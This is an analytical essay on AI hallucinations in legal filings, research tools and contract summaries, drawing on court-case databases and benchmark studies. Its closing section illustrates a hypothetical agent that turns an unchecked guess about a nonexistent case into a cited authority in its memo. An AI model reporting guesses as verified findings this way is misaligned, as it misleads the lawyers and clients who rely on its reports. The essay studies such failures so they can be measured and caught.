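Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, started the database in April 2025 to find out whether hallucinations in court were a real problem. By 23 November 2026, it listed 2,334 cases (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Demir's October count was 2,203, including 1,264 from 2026. Not all of them involve invented cases; 933 involve a real authority cited for something it does not support. Hicks notes that most of the people responsible were representing themselves.

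Robert reports that the number of cases fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The first eight weeks or so of the fourth quarter had 117, a pace that would give about 200 for the whole quarter. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools. Liu and colleagues describe the number of affected filings as growing steadily, but their graph shows a running total, which can't fall even if new cases become rarer.

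The recent figures are also likely to rise as Charlotin finds older decisions. At the end of December 2025, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at about 712. Demir's figures imply that by October 2026 the database held 939 decisions from before 2026, so Charlotin must have added more than 200 of them after 2025 ended. The fall between the first and third quarters of 2026 is only 86, so late additions could remove much or all of it. The fall in the fourth quarter looks too large for late additions to explain entirely, but that quarter's data are the least complete.

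Even a complete count would not be an error rate. The database covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. An invented citation has to pass through several stages to get there:

cases in the database = filings drafted with AI × share with a hallucination × share that someone notices × share that a court writes about × share that Charlotin finds

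Suppose people file 100,000 documents drafted with AI, 2 per cent contain a hallucination, and one in ten of those reaches the database. The database then has 200 entries. If the number of documents doubles while the share with a hallucination halves, there are still 200 entries, although the tools are twice as reliable. If judges then pay closer attention and one in five reaches the database, the count rises to 400 with no change in the tools.

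AI use is growing. Hicks cites a survey in which 96 per cent of law students working at firms over the summer of 2026 used AI at work, up from 80 per cent a year earlier. If cases are really falling despite this growth, that would suggest that a smaller share of AI-drafted filings contain hallucinations that courts notice. Better models or more careful checking by lawyers could explain this. Judges may also write about the problem less often now that it is familiar.

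Counts for a single country depend on which cases are included. Bot Mutiny reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments from England and Wales and found at least 25 cases from 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) had counted 100 cases across the United Kingdom by late October, but it includes suspected cases and is not limited to one year.

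Charlotin thinks there are not many cases, "all things considered". That is reasonable for court filings as a whole, since American courts alone receive millions of new cases a year. But it is weak evidence about the risk in a document drafted with AI, because nobody knows how many of those millions involve AI-drafted documents. Researchers could estimate that risk by drawing filings at random, asking the people who filed them whether they had used AI, and checking every citation, including those that no opponent or judge had questioned.

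## Why are real cases cited for things they do not say?

*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a real citation does not by itself make a legal claim reliable. Finding a cited case in a database shows that the case exists, but not that it supports the claim. According to figures Demir reports, about 42 per cent of the court matters listed in Charlotin's database in October 2026 involve a real authority cited for something it does not support. *Mata v. Avianca* is famous for its invented cases, but Charlotin lists seven instances of misrepresented case law in it as well as ten of fabricated case law.

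### Four kinds of misstatement

In the invented memo, Case A enforced a cap on liability between two businesses. Suppose the customer in Case A argued that the cap did not cover deliberate breaches. The court rejected this argument, but one dissenting judge accepted it. Suppose also that another real decision, Case C, held that a cap needs clear wording. An agent could misstate Case A in several ways.

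| Error | What the agent writes | Who really said it |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed outcome | "Case A refused to enforce the cap." | Nobody |
| Overbroad rule | "Case A holds that every cap on liability is enforceable." | Nobody |
| Wrong speaker | "Case A holds that a cap does not cover deliberate breaches." | The customer and the dissenting judge |
| Wrong case | "Case A holds that a cap needs clear wording." | The court in Case C |

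In the strict sense, a source error attributes genuine content to the wrong source, such as the wrong speaker or the wrong case. Reversing a case's outcome or stating its rule too broadly may not be a source error, because the content itself may be wrong whichever source is cited.

Speakers are easy to confuse in a court opinion because one judge, usually writing in a single style, reports the parties' arguments, the lower court's reasoning and passages from earlier cases. A dissent may follow in the same document. People also find it harder to tell two other people's words apart than to tell their own from someone else's.

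Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, found examples in the answers of commercial research tools. One answer stated that the court in *Bragg v. Linden Research* had recognised players' full intellectual property rights in what they created in the game Second Life, but the court had only described an announcement by the defendant, Linden. Another answer cited a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that doesn't exist. The claim attributed to it seems to have come from a 1996 court decision that the tool had retrieved, and was probably also wrong in law.

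When a tool states the opposite of a holding, the error can also be one of attribution. In *Chizmar v. Mackie*, a trial court refused damages for the emotional harm of a misdiagnosis that had caused no physical injury. Alaska's Supreme Court reversed that ruling, but a research tool presented it as the Supreme Court's own view. Tools could make this mistake with many opinions, because the opposite of a holding is often what the losing side argued or the lower court decided. But a matching passage in the opinion doesn't prove that the model used it, since the model could have produced the same sentence by dropping a "not".

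Some errors have more than one plausible explanation. One tool wrote that *United States v. Winter Rose Old Rock* recognised a section of federal criminal law as unconstitutional. The defendant argued this, but the court rejected it. The opinion also discussed a Supreme Court decision against one application of one subsection. Magesh and colleagues attribute the error in one place to confusing a party's argument with the court's ruling, and in another to misreading the Supreme Court's narrower decision. Either could be right, so any count of error types depends partly on how the person counting reads the case.

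Another source error is to present outdated law as current. LexisNexis's research tool described the rule in a Californian case, *Arturo D.*, as current law and cited *People v. Lopez*, the decision that overruled it. A court usually has to describe a rule to overrule it, so a search for the old rule will often find the overruling decision. Schnider's confabulating patients made a similar mistake when they treated real but outdated memories as current.

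### Commercial research tools

From March to May 2024, Magesh and colleagues tested three tools that retrieve documents before answering: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, both on Thomson Reuters's Westlaw platform. They used 202 questions, writing or adapting 162 and copying 40 from an existing set of legal test questions and a bar exam course. They registered all the questions publicly before the test, so they could not pick questions that made the tools look bad. Eighty were general research questions, 70 depended on the place or date, 30 asked for simple facts about cases and 22 contained a false premise.

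Legal experts graded the answers by hand. An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claim. It counted as incomplete if the tool declined to answer, did not address the question or gave no citation for its main points. A separate grader regraded 48 answers and agreed with 85 per cent of the original grades.

Lexis+ AI was accurate on 65 per cent of questions and hallucinated on about 17 per cent. AI-Assisted Research was accurate on 42 per cent and hallucinated on 33 per cent, perhaps partly because its answers were the longest, averaging 350 words. Ask Practical Law AI also hallucinated on about 17 per cent, but it gave incomplete answers to 62 per cent of questions because it searches only the company's own practice articles. If we exclude incomplete answers, hallucination rates rise to about 21 per cent for Lexis+ AI,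 44 per cent for AI-Assisted Research and nearly half for Ask Practical Law AI.

These rates include false statements of every kind, so they don't show how often the tools misstated a holding. Poor retrieval appears to have contributed to 47 per cent of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations but only 20 per cent of those from AI-Assisted Research. Errors of reasoning, which include misreading a relevant document, seem to have contributed to 28 and 61 per cent respectively. Better retrieval would therefore probably help Lexis+ AI more. These causes are partly guesswork, because Magesh and colleagues could see which documents each tool had retrieved but not which excerpts the model received.

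The software around a model can also hide a source. AI-Assisted Research often based a statement on an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool adds citations after writing its answer and leaves out cases that Westlaw has flagged as bad law. One answer stated an exception to a rule without a citation. The exception's wording appeared only in a search result below the answer, a Missouri case that the state's supreme court had overruled on that point. If they are right, the tool omits the citation where a reader most needs it and makes retrieved authority look like generated completion.

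The results are more than two years old. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) points out that the tests predate LexisNexis's Protégé, released in January 2025, and Westlaw's CoCounsel, released in August 2025. Magesh and colleagues also deliberately chose difficult questions, so the rates are not an estimate for everyday use.

There are few newer independent tests. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) finds that they appear slowly and measure different tasks, which makes it hard to tell whether the tools have improved. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) covers newer Westlaw and Lexis+ AI features, but those features compare statutes across American states and do not describe holdings.

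People who use or review these tools still report the problem. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a public defender describes asking the Westlaw and Lexis tools whether Missouri would recognise temporary insanity as a defence. The answer sounded reasonable, but the cited case did not say what the tool claimed. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2026 federal appeals decision, *United States v. Farris*, as an example of hallucination by research systems that use retrieval.

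In October 2026, a federal court in New York reviewed filings in *Mercante v. Tarzia*. Their author admitted taking propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without checking them. Demir cites the case as an example of the failure that Magesh and colleagues measured. These reports show that the problem continued after the 2024 tests, but not how common it is.

### Systems that answer from legislation

*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) studied eight systems built for research, each combining one of two search methods with one of four models. BM25 ranks passages by the words they share with the question, and E5 ranks them by similarity of meaning. The models were GPT-5, GPT-4 and two smaller open models. The systems answered 317 questions about the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and Luxembourg's civil code.

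The evaluation split each answer into factual claims and counted the answer as hallucinated if at least one claim lacked support or contradicted the evidence. The hallucination rate ranged from 8 per cent, for GPT-5 with BM25 on the civil code, to 48 per cent, for the smaller Llama model with E5 on the GDPR. About 61 per cent of the hallucinated answers contained only one unsupported or contradicted claim.

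Even a low error rate per claim can affect many answers. On the GDPR, GPT-5 with BM25 made an average of 17.9 claims per answer, and 1.5 per cent of them were hallucinated. If errors were independent and every answer had the average length, about 24 per cent of answers would contain at least one hallucinated claim. The observed share was 20 per cent. A reader who checked only a few claims in each answer could easily miss a hallucinated one.

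Questions with false premises test another kind of source error. One such question was how the GDPR requires organisations to submit their assessments and safeguards to a public registry, which it doesn't. A system that accepts the premise presents the user's assumption as law. Das and colleagues also tested six of the systems on 142 new questions written by a legal expert. On the GDPR questions, all six did worst when the premise was false, hallucinating in 12 to 54 per cent of those answers. On the civil code questions, only two of the six did worst when the premise was false.

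Magesh and colleagues, by contrast, found that the commercial tools were most accurate on questions with false premises. But they tested only 22 such questions, and the two studies used different models and covered different areas of law. Neither result is strong enough to settle how retrieval affects this error.

Das and colleagues tested systems on legislation, which contains no dissents or parties' arguments, so their study can't show how often systems confuse speakers. It also doesn't reliably separate unsupported claims from contradicted ones. Its stricter rate is supposed to count only contradictions, so it should never exceed the broader rate. But for GPT-5 with BM25 on the civil code, the stricter rate is 17 per cent of answers and the broader rate is 8 per cent. The two rates must come from different comparisons, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give the share of answers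 that are unsupported but not contradicted.

### Checking a claim against the whole decision

Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, used full court opinions to separate claims that an opinion contradicts from claims that it does not contain. Their test set, PARCEL, imitates the explanatory parenthetical, a short note that American legal writers often put after a citation to describe the case, such as "(holding that the cap was enforceable)".

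They selected 180 real parentheticals from 85 briefs filed in New York's highest court as examples of style. A language model then wrote up to ten supported claims about each of 85 decisions from 2024 and 2025. It altered these to produce claims that the decision contradicts and claims that the decision does not contain. The finished set has 3,396 claims: 849 supported, 1,698 contradicted and 849 absent.

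Seven models received one claim at a time with the full decision and had to choose the right label. Poor retrieval therefore couldn't explain their mistakes. Overall accuracy ranged from 81 per cent for Llama 3.3 to 97 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. Averaged over the seven, the models answered as follows:

| True label | Answered "supported" | Answered "contradicted" | Answered "absent" |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
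| Supported | 97.8% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| Contradicted | 4.3% | 94.3% | 1.4% |
| Absent | 15.4% | 5.4% | 79.2% |

The models accepted absent claims more than three times as often as contradicted ones. Llama 3.3 accounts for much of this gap because it accepted 49 per cent of absent claims. Without it, the average acceptance rate falls to 9.9 per cent for absent claims and stays at 4.3 per cent for contradicted ones. Gemini 3 Flash had almost no gap, accepting 3.7 per cent of absent claims and 3.4 per cent of contradicted ones.

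Absent claims may be harder to reject than contradicted ones because the model has to check the whole decision, not just find one conflicting passage. But this doesn't fully explain Llama 3.3's results, as a comparison with another model, GLM-4.7, shows. If we count accepted supported claims as hits and accepted absent claims as false alarms, both models lean towards accepting claims, with similar c values (−0.5 for GLM-4.7 and −0.6 for Llama 3.3). Llama 3.3 is much worse, however, at telling supported claims from absent ones, with a d' of about 1.3 compared with about 3.6 for GLM-4.7.

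PARCEL also shows that misstatements of a holding are hardest to catch when they credit the majority's holding to the dissent, or the reverse. These claims can repeat the opinion's reasoning correctly, so the model has to track who is speaking. Average accuracy on them was 0.86, compared with 0.96 when the claim reversed the outcome and 0.97 when it changed a condition, for example from "admissible if" to "admissible regardless of". Noticing a changed condition in a short claim is easier, however, than keeping every condition when summarising a contract.

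Models that did better overall weren't always better at judging the swapped claims. Llama 3.3, the weakest model overall, got 93 per cent of them right, compared with 86 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. Some of the errors may be defensible. If a claim attributes to the dissent something only the majority said, "absent" is arguably as good an answer as "contradicted", but it is scored as wrong in PARCEL.

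Demir and Canbaz report that performance dropped most on made-up references to other cases, which are claims that a decision discusses a relevant precedent it never mentions. Average accuracy was 0.72 on these claims and 0.80 on arguments that the court never addressed. But Llama 3.3 scored only 0.24 on the made-up references. Without it, the averages are about 0.83 and 0.84, so the difference comes almost entirely from that model.

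Gemini 3 Flash's lead also calls for caution because the model may have written the test claims. Demir and Canbaz name it as the model that extracted the parentheticals from the briefs, but say only that "the model" or "the LLM" wrote the claims. They name no other model when describing how they built the set. If Gemini 3 Flash wrote the claims, its own wording may have been easier for it to classify, and the labels may reflect its own reading of the decisions. Demir and Canbaz don't report that lawyers checked the labels. Repeating the test with claims written by a different model would show how much of the lead remains.

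Demir and Canbaz suggest combining models, since there were only eight claims on which all seven failed. But at least four models failed on 158 claims, so a simple majority vote would have chosen the right label for about 95 per cent of the set, less than Gemini 3 Flash achieved alone.

Such a check could still be useful. Suppose ten of a memo's 100 citations credit a case with something it doesn't contain. At the average rates, a model checking the memo would miss one or two of the ten and wrongly question about two of the other 90. It might miss more if it had also drafted the memo, because the knowledge that produced a false claim could also make the claim look right.

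### True in law but absent from the decision

Demir and Canbaz read the 27 claims that at least six models got wrong. Some contained very small changes, such as a swapped name. The models seemed to accept others because they were legally accurate, even though the decision didn't contain them.

Demir and Canbaz give the example of a short decision upholding a conviction under section 600(2)(a) of New York's Vehicle and Traffic Law. The test claim described it as an appeal from a conviction "involving leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The section does cover that offense, but the decision gives only the section number. PARCEL labels the claim absent, and the models frequently classified it as supported. Demir and Canbaz conclude that legal knowledge from training overrode the text.

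This is arguably not an error, because lawyers routinely translate section numbers into plain English, and a reader who knows the statute can tell from the decision what the case was about. PARCEL's definition of a supported claim requires the decision to provide enough evidence to conclude that the claim represents it accurately, but not to use the same words. The models' answer is reasonable under that definition.

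A reader can accept the objection and still use the four sources to record what happened. The claim depends on the decision for the section number and on the statute for the section's meaning. If an agent had retrieved both, the description would be an inference from two identified passages. The models in the test had only the decision, so the meaning of the section came from their training. That part is a generated completion, even though it is true. Looking up section 600 would turn the whole claim into an inference. Until someone does, checking the claim against the decision would not show whether the model had recalled the wrong offence.

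The wording of a claim also affects what can support it. "The defendant was convicted of leaving the scene of an accident" describes the case, and the statute can help to support it. "The court described the offence as leaving the scene of an accident" is about the court's words, which can't be established from the statute. If a memo cites the decision after the first sentence, a reader may believe that the court described the offence that way.

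The objection also affects PARCEL's main result, that models accepted 15.4 per cent of absent claims. Some of the accepted claims may be reasonable inferences of this kind, but the share is unknown because Demir and Canbaz examined only the hardest claims. To estimate it, lawyers could take a random sample of the accepted claims and mark which ones follow from the decision when it is read together with the statutes it cites.

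Knowledge from training is more dangerous when the law has changed. Magesh and colleagues asked Ask Practical Law AI about the constitutional test for abortion regulations. It answered that the "undue burden" standard applies before a fetus is viable, which was the law until the Supreme Court overruled it in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* in 2022. The tool cited three articles in support, but all three discuss the change, and one has "the Overturning of Roe v. Wade" in its title.

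Magesh and colleagues suggest that models can make this kind of error because they may have read far more text supporting a familiar rule than about an exception or change to it, and so follow their training over the retrieved document. The old standard had been law for thirty years, which fits that explanation. But the excerpts that reached the model may have left out the passages about *Dobbs*, in which case retrieval was at fault.

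## Why do limiting clauses disappear from accounts of a contract?

In the invented contract, clause 12.2 caps the supplier's liability at twelve months' fees "except for breach of clause 9 (confidentiality)". The memo states that the cap covers all claims. An agent could make the same mistake less obviously by writing only "The Supplier's liability is limited to twelve months' fees" and citing clause 12.2. That sentence is consistent with the clause, but if the supplier had leaked a customer's trade secrets, the customer would wrongly conclude that the cap applied.

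The exception could have gone missing in three ways:

- **Missing text.** The exception never reaches the model, because software split the contract in the wrong place or because the exception stands in a definition or another clause.
- **Compression.** The model receives the exception and drops it when shortening the clause.
- **Substitution.** The model reports the clause that contracts usually contain, which it learned in training, in place of the one in front of it.

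Only substitution is a failure of source monitoring, because the model presents a generated completion as contract text. When text is missing from the input, the model's account may match the passages it received, and the fault lies with the software that chose them. When compression drops the exception, the shortened sentence still comes from clause 12.2, so identifying its source correctly wouldn't restore the exception.

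### Exceptions that never reach the model

Retrieval software usually splits a long document into chunks and gives the model the ones that best match the question. *Chunking German Legal Code* (2026) compared ways of splitting Germany's civil code and found that fixed-size chunking "routinely separates conditions from consequences". Search worked best when the chunks followed the code's sections and subsections.

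Cutting at those boundaries would keep clause 12.2 whole, but that wouldn't help if the clause capped only "Capped Claims" and a definition thirty pages earlier excluded confidentiality claims from that term. *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets* (2025) gives a similar example, an exception in a privacy policy that depends on definitions much earlier in the document. None of the methods in the German comparison follows cross-references. *CRAwLeR* (2026) tests search on passages whose relevance shows only through a cross-reference, and *StrucChunk* (2026) measures how many cross-references survive the cutting. All this research is about search, so it explains how an exception can fail to reach the model but not how often the final answer omits one.

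*When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions about documents, including contracts, with and without the document's own definition of a term. On a set of synthetic questions, DeepSeek V4 Flash was right 70 per cent of the time without the definition and 97 per cent with it. It scored 95 per cent when given an explanation that a model had drafted from the source, and 71 per cent when it wrote its own explanation from its prior knowledge.

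Here, a model without the contract's definition of a term substitutes the meaning it already knows. In some cases the model also gave the same wrong answer when asked again, so a lawyer who repeated the question to check the answer would be falsely reassured.

Research on exceptions in contracts goes back at least to *ContractNLI* (Koreeda and Manning, 2021). Earlier datasets had mostly tested whether software could find a type of clause, which doesn't require working out what the clause provides. *ContractNLI* paired 607 non-disclosure agreements with 17 fixed statements, such as "Some obligations of Agreement may survive termination." A model had to decide whether each agreement supported each statement, contradicted it or didn't mention it.

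They then looked at exceptions that reverse a rule, as when an agreement forbids disclosure to anyone "except its employees or partners". Of the 61 agreements they examined for this, 59 per cent had such an exception in the same passage as the rule, and 44 per cent had one in a different passage, sometimes pages away. The table gives their best model's accuracy separately for the more common and the less common of the two answers, "supports" and "contradicts".

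| Exception that reverses the rule | More common answer | Less common answer | Average of the two |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None in the same passage | 91% | 77% | 84% |
| In the same passage | 92% | 40% | 66% |
| None in another passage | 98% | 72% | 85% |
| In another passage | 90% | 0% | 45% |

The fall from 85 to 45 per cent is based on very few examples. The 61 agreements and 17 statements make 1,037 pairs. About 7 per cent of these had a distant exception, and the less common answer was right in 6 per cent of those, so the zero is based on only four or five pairs.

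The cause of the fall is also uncertain. The model could read only 512 tokens at a time, and the average agreement had 2,254, so the model often did not see a rule and a distant exception together. But a model that ignored the agreement and always gave the more common answer would score 100 per cent where that answer was correct and 0 per cent where it was not, which is close to the 90 and 0 per cent in the table. Missing text and substitution may both have contributed. Splitting can hardly have caused the errors when the exception was in the same passage as the rule, yet accuracy on the less common answer was still far lower than without an exception.

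Koreeda and Manning expected references to definitions to cause trouble too, but found that they didn't. However, the more common answer was right in every one of their examples with a definition, so the comparison didn't include the kind of case where the model did worst.

Current models can read a whole contract at once, so most agreements no longer need to be split. However, *ContraVis* (2026), which describes software for finding contradictions in contracts, suggests that models may still do worse when related clauses are far apart. Its comparison covers only four contracts with planted contradictions, so the effect of distance is worth testing, but the paper doesn't yet show that distance makes models miss exceptions.

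### Exceptions lost in shortening

People lose exceptions too, and often without any confusion about sources. Fuzzy-trace theory, which the psychologists Charles Brainerd and Valerie Reyna developed, holds that people store a verbatim trace of a text's exact words and, in parallel, a gist trace of its general meaning. The verbatim trace fades faster, and people tend to reason from the gist even while they still have both.

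A lawyer who read clause 12.2 last month may remember that it limits the supplier's liability to a year's fees but forget the exception. The lawyer still knows that the limit came from the contract. Gist memory is therefore a better human parallel for compression than source monitoring.

Readers differ in what they take to be the gist. In a 1967 experiment by Jacqueline Sachs, people who had heard a passage soon stopped noticing changes to a sentence's wording but still noticed most changes to its meaning. An exception is part of a clause's meaning, but someone reading for the general commercial terms may never have registered it as important. The parallel with models is also incomplete. It applies to which details survive shortening but not to forgetting, because the words of clause 12.2 stay in the context window and the model can go back to them.

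Yadav and Gurugubelli (2026), in *LegalHalluLens*, provide evidence from contracts that splitting can't explain. They gave four models the full text of 510 commercial contracts and asked them to extract 41 types of clause. Another model, acting as judge, compared each extracted clause with the experts' version and labelled the errors, which included missing conditions and extra ones. To compare the two, Yadav and Gurugubelli calculated:

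direction = (percentage of errors that add a condition − percentage that drop one) ÷ 100

GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-32B both made an error in about 52 per cent of the clauses they found, but Qwen dropped conditions more often than it added them, while GPT-5.2 did the reverse. Dropped conditions made up 23.7 per cent of Qwen's errors, and its score of −0.202 implies that added ones made up about 3.5 per cent. Added conditions made up 21.0 per cent of GPT-5.2's errors, and its score of +0.161 implies that dropped ones made up about 4.9 per cent. Qwen therefore dropped a condition in about 12 per cent of all the clauses it found, and GPT-5.2 in about 2.5 per cent.

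These figures are rough. The judge compared each answer with the experts' excerpt, not with the contract, so an "extra" condition might be a real exception from a clause the experts hadn't marked. Nobody checked the judge's labels against lawyers' labels. Between 62 and 71 per cent of the errors went into a separate category for wrong scope, which could contain more dropped limits. Giving the models whole contracts rules out missing text as the cause, but it doesn't show whether the cause was compression or substitution.

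Yadav and Gurugubelli also tried to correct the errors. In a test on 120 contracts, they had a smaller model, Gemma, play several roles that challenged its own extractions, for example by asking whether it had captured every carve-out. This cut invented clauses from 524 to 287, but content errors in real clauses only fell from 642 to 641. For clauses about obligations and rights, the direction score moved from −0.078 to −0.014, which could mean that Gemma dropped fewer conditions or that it added more.

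A larger body of evidence on shortening comes from science. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, collected 4,900 summaries by ten models of 200 abstracts and 100 full articles. They looked for three ways of making a conclusion broader:

- leaving out who or how many it applies to, as in "parental warmth is protective"
- changing the past tense to the present
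- turning a finding into a recommendation

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad conclusion of this kind, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries. With an instruction to avoid inaccuracies in the prompt, the number rose to 80. Across the models, that instruction nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the output is, from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds by 76 per cent. Summaries by DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B contained broad conclusions 26 to 73 percentage points more often than the originals, but for the Claude models the difference never exceeded 20 points.

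Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' article summaries with medical experts' summaries of the same articles. The experts' conclusions were not significantly broader than the articles'. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. The abstract's phrase "nearly five times more likely" overstates the difference in probability. If 20 per cent of the experts' summaries had contained a broad conclusion, for example, about 55 per cent of the models' would have.

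Two of these results probably matter for contracts. Careful people can shorten a text without broadening its meaning, so a word limit doesn't fully justify a summary that is broader than the original. Telling a model to be accurate may not help, so a lawyer would do better to ask explicitly for the exceptions.

The percentages don't carry over to contracts. Changing "reduced" to "reduces" has no real counterpart in a contract, nor does turning a result into a recommendation. The most frequent change, leaving out a quantity or a group of patients, is much closer to leaving out "except for breach of clause 9". But science summaries also normally use general statements in the present tense, so the models may have been imitating that style rather than dropping detail to save space. All ten models date from early 2025 or before.

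### The usual clause in place of the actual one

Models can often predict what a contract clause provides without seeing it. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, hid one clause in each of 119 recent commercial contracts. They gave six models the rest of the contract and four options for what the hidden clause provided. The models chose correctly 87 per cent of the time.

The models were right 93.6 per cent of the time when the hidden clause matched the usual market or legal rule, and 59.8 per cent of the time when it reversed that rule. All six models failed on the same five contracts, each of which reversed a usual rule. One, for instance, let a licensee pass on its rights to anyone without the licensor's consent. A model sorted the clauses into usual and unusual, so the exact percentages are only suggestive.

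In a related test on three contracts, the models were right 88 per cent of the time when given the rest of the contract and 68 per cent when given only its title. Lawyers also relied on expectations. On a contract for supplying bottles, they did worse than people without legal training, mostly because they chose the common arrangement, in which a buyer pays only for what it has formally ordered, although the parties had agreed to something else.

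A model is sensible to guess the usual clause when the real one is hidden. Substitution means giving the usual clause even though the model can see the real one, and Arbel and Hoffman's main experiment doesn't test that. The experiments on capital cities and purple grass show that a model sometimes follows its training over a document it has just read, but they involve single familiar facts. In the PARCEL test, models were very good at spotting an altered condition when given a short claim to compare with a court decision, so they can evidently use the text when the task is comparison.

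Yadav and Gurugubelli found that four models gave the wrong content for 67 to 74 per cent of the clauses the models located about amounts and thresholds. They attribute these errors to the models substituting familiar figures from training, such as liability caps of $5 million or $10 million. This explanation is plausible but untested. They could test it by checking whether the wrong figures match the familiar ones.

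It is also unclear what terms a model treats as typical of a liability cap. *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency* (2026) examined clauses that models drafted and found that their liability clauses tended to exclude all liability and omit exceptions for fraud. One example reads, "Provider shall not be liable for any damages under any circumstances." A model that relied on this pattern when describing a contract could easily write that the cap covers all claims.

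Many negotiated contracts, however, exempt confidentiality from the cap, as clause 12.2 does. A model that had learned this pattern would tend to keep the exception, and might add it to a contract that had none. So substitution can add exceptions as well as drop them, which may explain some of GPT-5.2's extra conditions.

### Why citation checks miss an omission

A citation check starts from a sentence in the memo and looks for a passage that supports it. "The Supplier's liability is limited to twelve months' fees" would probably pass, because clause 12.2 contains that limit. But the memo omits the exception, so the checker has no reason to look for it, and the memo can mislead the client even if every sentence has a source.

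If the agent never retrieved the limiting clause, reading the retrieved passages carefully won't help. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* points out that an answer can be consistent with all the text the model was given and still be wrong under the contract as a whole.

Automated checkers can have the same weakness by design. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes a model that checked AI-written clinical notes in a working product. Its instructions were not to flag information as an error if it was present in the conversation but absent from the note. The rule has an obvious purpose, since any summary leaves most things out, but it also applies when the note omits an allergy.

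A checker without such a rule may still accept an incomplete account. In an example from *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a test based on Korean court decisions, a summary correctly stated that a contract was void because one party lacked the capacity to make decisions, but it omitted both courts' reasoning and the fact that the plaintiff's filing remained valid. Qwen3.5-9B accepted the summary. The expert who reviewed the example called this "a retention failure rather than a hallucination failure".

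Benchmarks can also make omissions hard to count. Zhou and colleagues count exception omission as an error only where the missing exception decides the answer. They treat quoting part of a provision while leaving out its qualification as a separate type of error. They report agents' error rates for broader groups, such as errors of legal doctrine, but not for exception omission alone. Their exceptions also come mainly from Chinese law, not from contract terms.

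Finding an omission requires starting from the source. *OmitEHR* (2026) does this by scoring every sentence in a hospital record twice. The first score estimates how likely a clinician would be to include the sentence's content in a summary, based on summaries that clinicians wrote. The second shows whether the AI-written summary states the content directly, reflects it indirectly or leaves it out. A sentence is a likely omission if clinicians would probably include its content and the summary leaves it out.

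A similar tool for contracts could list every "except", "unless" and "subject to" and look for each in the memo. It would miss limits in a definition that uses none of those words. Learning from past summaries which exceptions matter would not be reliable either, because unusual exceptions, which a client most needs to hear about, would rarely appear in them.

### How an experiment could separate the causes

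The rate at which exceptions disappear doesn't reveal the cause. In a simplified model, where substitution always removes the exception:

share of exceptions kept = r × (1 − s) × k

Here r is the probability that the exception reaches the model, s is the probability that the model substitutes the usual clause for it, and k is the probability that the exception survives shortening. If r is 0.9, s is 0.1 and k is 0.8, the model keeps about 65 per cent of exceptions. A system that received the exception 65 per cent of the time and never substituted or dropped anything would get the same score but need a different repair.

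Researchers could separate the causes by editing real contracts so that only a few features changed. They would put the exception in the same sentence as the cap, in the next clause or in a definition forty pages away. They would limit the summary to 25 words, to 150 words or not at all. Some contracts would have a common exception, such as confidentiality, others a rare one, such as late delivery of spare parts, and others none. The model would summarize each version once with the whole contract in its context window and once with ordinary retrieval, and the researchers would log which passages reached it. They would then ask the model directly whether any claims fell outside the cap.

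| Change | Missing text predicts | Compression predicts | Substitution predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exception further from the cap | More omissions, but only with retrieval | Little change | Little change |
| Shorter summary | Little change | More omissions | Little change |
| Rare exception instead of a common one | Little change | Little change, unless rarity makes it stand out | More omissions |
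| No exception in the contract | No invented exception | No invented exception | A common exception sometimes appears |
| Direct question about exceptions | Still wrong | Usually right | Often wrong, with the usual exceptions in the answer |

The causes can also combine. If retrieval misses the definition and the model fills the gap from training, it would happen to restore common exceptions but not rare ones, so distance would seem to matter only for rare exceptions. If distance increased omissions even with the whole contract in the context window, none of the three causes would explain it well. More likely, the model would have failed to connect two passages it had.

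Lawyers should write summaries under the same word limits as the model, because a good lawyer might also leave out the exception in 25 words. Contracts without an exception need as much attention as those with one, because a model could score well on omissions by adding "subject to the usual exceptions" to every cap, without having read any of the exceptions.

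## What changes when the agent works in many steps?

An agent researching a point of law may write the same claim in a note, a summary of its notes, a draft and a revision. Each version builds on the one before, and the agent can leave out the claim's source in any of them. The extra steps also give the agent more chances to look the claim up.

### From search result to memo

There is no Case B in the invented memo, but the sentence about it could have started as an openly marked guess. The run might go like this:

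| Step | What the agent writes | How Case B appears |
|---|---|---|
| Search | A query about deliberate breach, which finds no new decision | Not mentioned |
| Note | "Deliberate breach probably capped too. Case B? Not found, check." | An unchecked guess |
| Summary of notes | "Deliberate breach: capped (Case B)." | A research finding |
| Draft | "Under Case B, the cap applies even if the breach was deliberate." | Retrieved authority |
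| Revision | The same sentence, kept because it matches the summary | Checked authority |

Once the summary drops the words "not found, check", a generated completion looks like something the agent found. The agent can't correct this during revision if it compares the draft only with the summary. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same problem when one agent checks another's work and receives a polished answer without the doubts that should have prompted a closer look.

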